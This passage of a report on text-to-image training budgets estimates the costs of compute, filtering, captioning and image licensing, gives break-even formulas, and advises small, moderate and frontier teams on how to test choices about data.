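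The "upper bound" also depends on how developers select the pictures. Suppose a teacher draws the right number of objects 60 percent of the time, and a reliable checker throws out the mistakes. The student then trains only on correct pictures, so it could end up drawing the right number more often than its teacher. Ma and colleagues checked the pictures in Fine-T2I this way. But selection does much less to change style, because if all of the teacher's pictures have the same glossy skin and golden light, the best ones will too.

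In Aubin and colleagues' small experiments, FID got much worse only when no real images were left, which suggests that Krea's ban may be stricter than many developers need. The experiments don't show whether Krea itself needs the ban, because FID might not detect a subtle look that the images share.

### How to catch each failure

The right check depends on what the developer suspects:

| Possible failure | Measurement that would reveal it |
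|---|---|
| Training prompts copy the test | Search the captions for the test's templates, retrain without the matches, and test the same skills with new objects and wording |
| The automatic judge is out of date | Ask people to judge a sample of accepted and rejected pictures |
| A filter changes who appears | Compare word frequencies in the captions before and after, then count who appears for neutral prompts such as "a ceo" |
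| A filter removes rare subjects | Calculate the retention rate for each subject, and compare pictures of the worst-hit ones with reference photographs |
| The model inherits a look | Count styles that the prompt didn't ask for, and measure how much pictures from the same prompt differ |
| The model copies training images | Search the training set for the nearest match to each generated picture |

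*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) includes a simple test for an inherited style. A vision-language model answers four yes-or-no questions about every picture to find visual habits that the prompt didn't call for. Choosing the questions is difficult because someone has to notice a habit before they can ask about it.

Counting words in captions is the quickest of these checks. OpenAI did it for hundreds of millions of images in a few minutes, and a developer can do it before training. It finds only what the captions mention, so it works better after recaptioning than on alt-text. Counting what appears in generated pictures is also practical. With 400 pictures for one prompt, the standard error of a proportion is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a shift like the one in DALL-E 2's pictures of executives.

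## How should a developer divide a budget between data, computing power and model design?

A developer with a budget doesn't need to know whether data, size or design matters most in general, only which will gain most from the next dollar. Compute multipliers help to answer this. Suppose a developer has *B* dollars, spends *s* of them on data and the rest on training, and the data work yields a multiplier *m(s)*. Then

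effective training budget = m(s) · (B − s)

Another dollar for data is worth spending as long as it raises the multiplier by a larger percentage than it lowers the training budget. An extra $1,600 of data work has to raise the multiplier by about 10 percent for a team with $16,000 for training, but by only 0.01 percent for a company with $16 million.

The same rule applies to model design, though the main cost there is often engineers' time. Published improvements such as REPA cost little to add, so they are worth adopting first at almost any budget.

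### What one training run costs

Take a denoiser with 2 billion parameters. At 200 image tokens per parameter it should train on 400 billion tokens. With 1,024 tokens per picture of 512 by 512 pixels, that is about 390 million pictures, counting repeats. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, training takes about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. (The curve that Chickering and colleagues fitted implies about 7 × 10²¹ for this network, because their count of operations is higher than the rule of thumb.)

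To turn FLOPs into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOPs / (peak FLOPs per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of the processor's peak speed that training achieves, which they put at 15 to 35 percent. An H100, a common training processor, peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second. Renting one cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At 25 percent utilization, the run takes about 5,400 GPU-hours and costs about $16,000. The cost falls to about $11,000 at 35 percent utilization and rises to about $27,000 at 15 percent.

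A small team may pay more than this. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised price at $3.53.

The estimate also covers only one successful run at one resolution. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If a small image team divided its spending in the same proportions, its computing bill would be $70,000 to $170,000, not $16,000.

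### What scoring and captioning cost

Suppose the team has 110 million images, as many as *LACON* used. If a filter keeps 65 percent of them, the model makes about 5 passes over the data, compared with 71 passes if the filter keeps 5 percent.

Scoring images can be almost free because small vision models are fast. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) used about 24 GPU-hours to compute numerical summaries of the LAION-400M collection. At that rate, 110 million images would take about 7 GPU-hours, or $20.

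Heavier filters can cost more than training. Aubin and colleagues used about 14 percent of MONET's GPU-hours, or 24,500, for a filtering stage that included watermark detection for roughly 110 million images. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the cheaper L40S processor at 97 cents an hour on one marketplace. Even at that price, the filtering stage would cost about $24,000.

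Captioning is usually the largest item. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes eight H200 processors that together write about 90 captions a second. The price of an H200 is hard to pin down, since Mills lists it at $3.62 an hour in October and EconoTimes at $6.88 in late November. These are the resulting costs for one caption per image:

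| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 5,400 | $16,000 |
| Captioning all 110 million images | 2,700 | $9,800 to $18,700 |
| Captioning the best 65% | 1,800 | $6,400 to $12,100 |
| Captioning the best 5% | 140 | $500 to $900 |

Captioning the whole pool therefore costs about as much as training. It makes sense to filter before captioning, but a team shouldn't choose a very strict filter just for the savings. *LACON*'s strictest filter did much worse than no filter, in a run that made 56 passes over the data instead of 71.

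The choice of captioner can affect the budget even more than the choice of filter. MONET's recaptioning took about 50 times as many GPU-hours as this estimate for a slightly larger pool, partly because several models captioned each image.

### When captions pay for themselves

If data work costs *D* and training costs *T*, the work pays for itself in a single run when

m > 1 + D/T

Captioning the whole pool therefore needs a multiplier of 1.6 to 2.2. Better captions probably provide that, since they raised the GenEval score in the Stable Diffusion 3 test by roughly as much as quadrupling the compute did for *LACON*.

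For a $1,600 training run, the same captions would break even only at a multiplier of 7 to 13, so the team should use a dataset that someone else has already captioned. For a $160,000 run, a multiplier of 1.06 to 1.12 would be enough.

*LACON*'s method of labelling poor images can be judged in the same way. The labels use scores that a filter would need anyway, but the team also has to caption the 38.5 million images it would otherwise have discarded, which adds $3,400 to $6,500. For *LACON*'s smaller model, labels raised GenEval by 1.6 points more than the best filter did, roughly equivalent to using 1.4 times the compute. That is worth about $7,000 on a $16,000 run, so labelling roughly covers its added cost, before counting any benefit for rare subjects.

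### The case for spending 80 percent on data

Idahl, in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, a position paper about language models, recommends a much larger share for data. The full argument is in *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026), which Idahl published in February as a community article on the site of the AI company Hugging Face. (It is not the company's own position.)

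Idahl starts from the same break-even point, written as a share of the total budget:

largest share for data = 1 − 1/m

With a multiplier of 6, meaning that better data cuts the training compute needed to a sixth, a project can move 83 percent of its compute from training to data and still get an equally good model. Idahl finds multipliers of about 6 to 9 in several projects. In one, filtering web pages for educational value let a model match the baseline with 38 billion tokens instead of 300 billion. Idahl therefore considers 80 percent a conservative share of compute to spend on data.

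However, data work stops being worthwhile at break-even. A project that spends 80 percent of its budget on data to get a multiplier of 6 has an effective training budget of 6 × 0.2, or 1.2 times what it started with. The educational filter gave a much larger gain. The whole project took about 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6 percent of the 5 million in the large training run Idahl compares it with. A multiplier of 7.9 on the remaining 98.4 percent gives an effective budget 7.8 times as large.

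Idahl takes this as a sign that developers invest too little in data. They may, but a cheap first gain doesn't show that the next one will be cheap. Suppose the multiplier grows as a power of data spending, so that m = k·sᵃ. Setting the derivative of the effective budget to zero gives

best share for data = a / (1 + a)

Eighty percent is the best share only if *a* is 4, meaning that doubling the data budget multiplies *m* by 16. If doubling it only doubles *m*, the best share is 50 percent. None of the projects that Idahl cites measures *a*.

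The multipliers for image filtering are also lower. For *LACON*'s smaller model, they are roughly 1.2 for DPG-Bench, 1.6 for GenEval and 4.3 for FID, which give break-even shares of 17, 38 and 77 percent. A developer who cares mostly about prompt-following, which DPG-Bench and GenEval measure, could easily overspend on filters.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as data work. Idahl includes much of reinforcement learning, because the model generates examples and a checker selects the good ones. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai already spend 77 to 90 percent of their research compute on something other than final training runs, but nobody outside these companies knows how much of that is data work. Under a broad enough definition, large companies may already be close to Idahl's 80 percent.

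### What it would cost to pay for the images

None of these figures includes the cost of the images. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models. The estimate is based on people writing 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. Even with these low assumptions, the text would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. For DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train, it would cost about 6,000 times as much.

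Kandpal and Raffel deliberately kept these assumptions low. They value the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, although its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. But they estimate the cost of replacing the text, not the price of a licence to use it.

The same method gives a similar result for pictures. If each of the 110 million pictures took one minute to make, at $3.85 an hour, making them all would cost $7 million, about 440 times as much as the training run.

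Licences would cost far more at retail prices. At the $10 that Ma and colleagues give as the price of a high-quality photograph, the pool would cost $1.1 billion. Large buyers surely pay less per picture, but even at one cent each the total would be $1.1 million, about 70 times the cost of training. A team that has to pay for every image should therefore buy a small set for fine-tuning and pretrain on openly licensed pictures.

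AI-generated pictures are cheaper, but the price depends on the generator. *Fill the GAP* (2026) puts the cost of making pictures for 49,000 training examples with Google's Nano Banana 2 at about $3,310, or 7 cents per example. An open model can be about 100 times cheaper. One in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) takes 1.75 seconds per picture on an A100 processor, which costs 0.07 cents at Mills's price of $1.38 an hour.

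Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that two of the largest laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has taken in more than $1 billion in revenue. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and most of the money probably goes to text and software tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much an image generator's developer should spend on data.

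### How to test a choice about data

A developer can't learn from published results which filter or captioner will work best on a particular pool of data. Reports also usually describe what worked and leave out the failures, as Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out. One principle in the playbook, a guide to training language models, is that "every big model starts with a small ablation", a run that changes one thing to see what difference it makes.

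For the 2-billion-parameter model, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. **Train small models that differ in one data choice.** A model with 250 million parameters, trained at the same 200 tokens per parameter, needs an eighth of the pictures and 1/64 of the compute, so each run costs about $250. Test the filter, the captions and the mix of sources separately.
2. **Shrink the pool as well as the model.** The small model trains on only 49 million pictures. With the full pool, it would see the strictest selection 9 times instead of 71, which would hide the harm from repetition. Drawing a random eighth of the pool before filtering restores the right number of passes.
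3. **Measure the noise.** Train each version with three random seeds. If scores from different seeds vary by 2 points, a filter that gains 1 point hasn't yet shown anything.
4. **Repeat the best candidates at a second size.** A model with 500 million parameters costs about $1,000 per run. If the order changes between the two sizes, the larger model is the better guide. If two filters tie, choose the looser one, since the best filter tends to loosen as compute grows.
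5. **Label the doubtful images.** Include one version that keeps the images near the threshold and gives the model their quality scores.
6. **Ask people.** Show them pairs of pictures from the two best versions, using prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Training seven versions with three seeds each, then three versions with two seeds each at the larger size, would cost about $11,000. That is a lot compared with a $16,000 run, but in *LACON* results differed more between the strictest and mildest filters than between the two model sizes.

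Results from very small models can be misleading. Chickering and colleagues excluded their 60-million-parameter model because it didn't fit the pattern of the others. Including it would have lowered their estimate of the best ratio from 199 tokens per parameter to 186. They also used scaling rules called μP to avoid retuning the learning rate for each size. They checked the rules on their three smallest models, then applied the same base learning rate to the rest. Without such rules, a change in ranking between two sizes could come from a badly chosen learning rate rather than the data.

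The human test is the cheapest step. If people prefer one version 55 percent of the time, 800 comparisons with different prompts give about an 80 percent chance of detecting that preference. With three judges per pair and 20 seconds per judgment, the judging takes about 13 hours. Kandpal and Raffel cite rates of $1 to $50 an hour for data annotation, so the test costs at most about $700. The judges should rate how good an image looks separately from how well it matches the prompt, because curation often improves only one.

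### Advice for a team that fine-tunes an open model

This team gets its architecture and pretraining for free, so its most important design decision is which model to start from. It should then spend nearly all its money on choosing pictures. At the H100 price, Alchemist's tuning runs would cost $35 to $1,700 each, while licensing its 3,350 pictures at $10 each would cost $33,500.

Human selection can also cost more than training. A project like Emu might require annotators to look at 200,000 candidates for 10 seconds each, which would take about 560 hours and cost about $8,300 at $15 an hour. Automatic scores can shorten the list, but people should check the final set because Yandex's experiments showed that a poor score produces a worse model.

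If the problem is prompt-following and not looks, the team can choose between reinforcement learning and simply generating several pictures and keeping the best. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* compares the costs. Generating 16 pictures and picking one takes 28.7 seconds of A100 time, about a cent per prompt. Reinforcement learning gives good results from a single picture, but one well-known training run took about 2,000 GPU-hours. It pays for itself after about 267,000 prompts:

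break-even number of prompts = training time / (28.7 − 1.75 seconds)

A newer method needs only about 90 hours on faster processors and breaks even after about 36,000 prompts. A designer who makes a few hundred pictures a month is therefore better off picking from several attempts, while a busy website is better off training the model. Both calculations assume that software can identify a good picture, which is easier when the test is the number of objects than when it is beauty.

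### Advice for a team that pretrains at moderate scale

The playbook's first question for anyone planning a commercial model is "why can't you use an existing model?" A team with $100,000 should have a good answer, such as a need for clear rights to the training images or for a kind of picture that existing models draw badly.

A team that does pretrain should start with an existing dataset and architecture. The MONET dataset includes captions, numerical summaries for finding duplicates, and labels for objects and faces. Training the 2-billion-parameter model would take fewer than four passes through its 104 million images. MONET also includes images already compressed by one autoencoder. Using them saves computing time but ties the team to that autoencoder and its limits on fine detail, so a team that needs sharp small text may have to compress the images again with a different one.

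The team should then spend its own data budget where public datasets are weak. For a generator of technical diagrams, 100,000 well-described diagrams would probably help more than another 10 million ordinary photographs. Captioning 100,000 images takes only a few GPU-hours, so the team can afford a better captioner and people to check the captions.

Once the data are reasonably good, more training is the safer use of leftover money. Its effect is predictable, and training a small model for longer than is ideal does little harm. Research into new architectures is the worst investment at this scale, because the team would need many experiments to find something that larger groups may publish for free.

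### Advice for a frontier laboratory

In the largest training runs, even a small percentage saving can justify a large data project. If a run costs $100 million, a 1 percent saving is worth $1 million, enough to caption the 110 million images more than 50 times. A frontier laboratory should pay for better captioners, careful checks of rare subjects and licences for pictures that the open web lacks. Buying everything still wouldn't make sense, because six million photographs at $10 each would have to raise the multiplier to 1.6 to pay for themselves in one run.

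Design research is also most useful here, because some improvements gain value as compute grows, and a laboratory can't copy solutions to problems that nobody else has reached. It should test such changes at several sizes and measure how the advantage grows, since a multiplier of 1.1 in a small run could become much larger in a big one.

### Reuse and the supply of images

A dataset that serves several models can cost more than the break-even rule for a single run suggests. For *k* training runs, the condition becomes

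m > 1 + D / (k·T)

Captioning the example pool for three $16,000 runs needs a multiplier of only 1.2 to 1.4. Idahl considers reusing data in this way the main long-term reason to favour it, since newer models soon replace old ones, while public text collections have trained several generations. Idahl also notes that datasets can lose value as facts go out of date and test questions leak into the data, and that legal problems can make a collection unusable. Captions may become outdated faster than pictures, because each new captioner describes more detail and costs less to run.

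A dataset can also become too small. Luma's formula gives the number of pictures that larger budgets call for:

| Compute (FLOPs) | Approximate cost | Pictures, counting repeats | Passes over 1.3 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | $33,000 | 460 million | 0.4 |
| 10²⁴ | $3.3 million | 4.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 10²⁶ | $330 million | 46 billion | 36 |

The last two rows go far beyond the compute that Luma tested, and 1.3 billion is roughly what Microsoft kept for Mage-Flow. A moderate-sized team is therefore far from running out of images, but a frontier laboratory might be close to it, particularly for subjects with few good pictures. Training at higher resolution eases the shortage.

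A filter that suits this year's model is probably too strict for one with 100 times the compute. If developers keep the rejected images and their scores, they can loosen the filter later and will only need to caption the images they add back.

### What changes when AI systems run the experiments

AI agents are well suited to testing data choices, since each test involves changing a filter, training a small model and comparing scores. The computing for each run costs $250, so an engineer's time can easily cost more. If agents take over the work, a developer can afford to test hundreds of filters instead of seven, and the best budget split shifts from salaries toward small training runs.

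More tests also mean more false discoveries. If an agent tries 100 equally good filters and random variation in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points above the average by luck alone. That is more than most real gains from filtering. The agent should therefore retrain the winner with new seeds, and a person should make sure it has no access to the final test prompts.

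AI agents can't remove the need for larger training runs either. Ho notes that automated research may not progress quickly without more training compute, because some improvements show their value only at scale. An agent that works only with small models will also tend to recommend data filters that are too strict for a large model.
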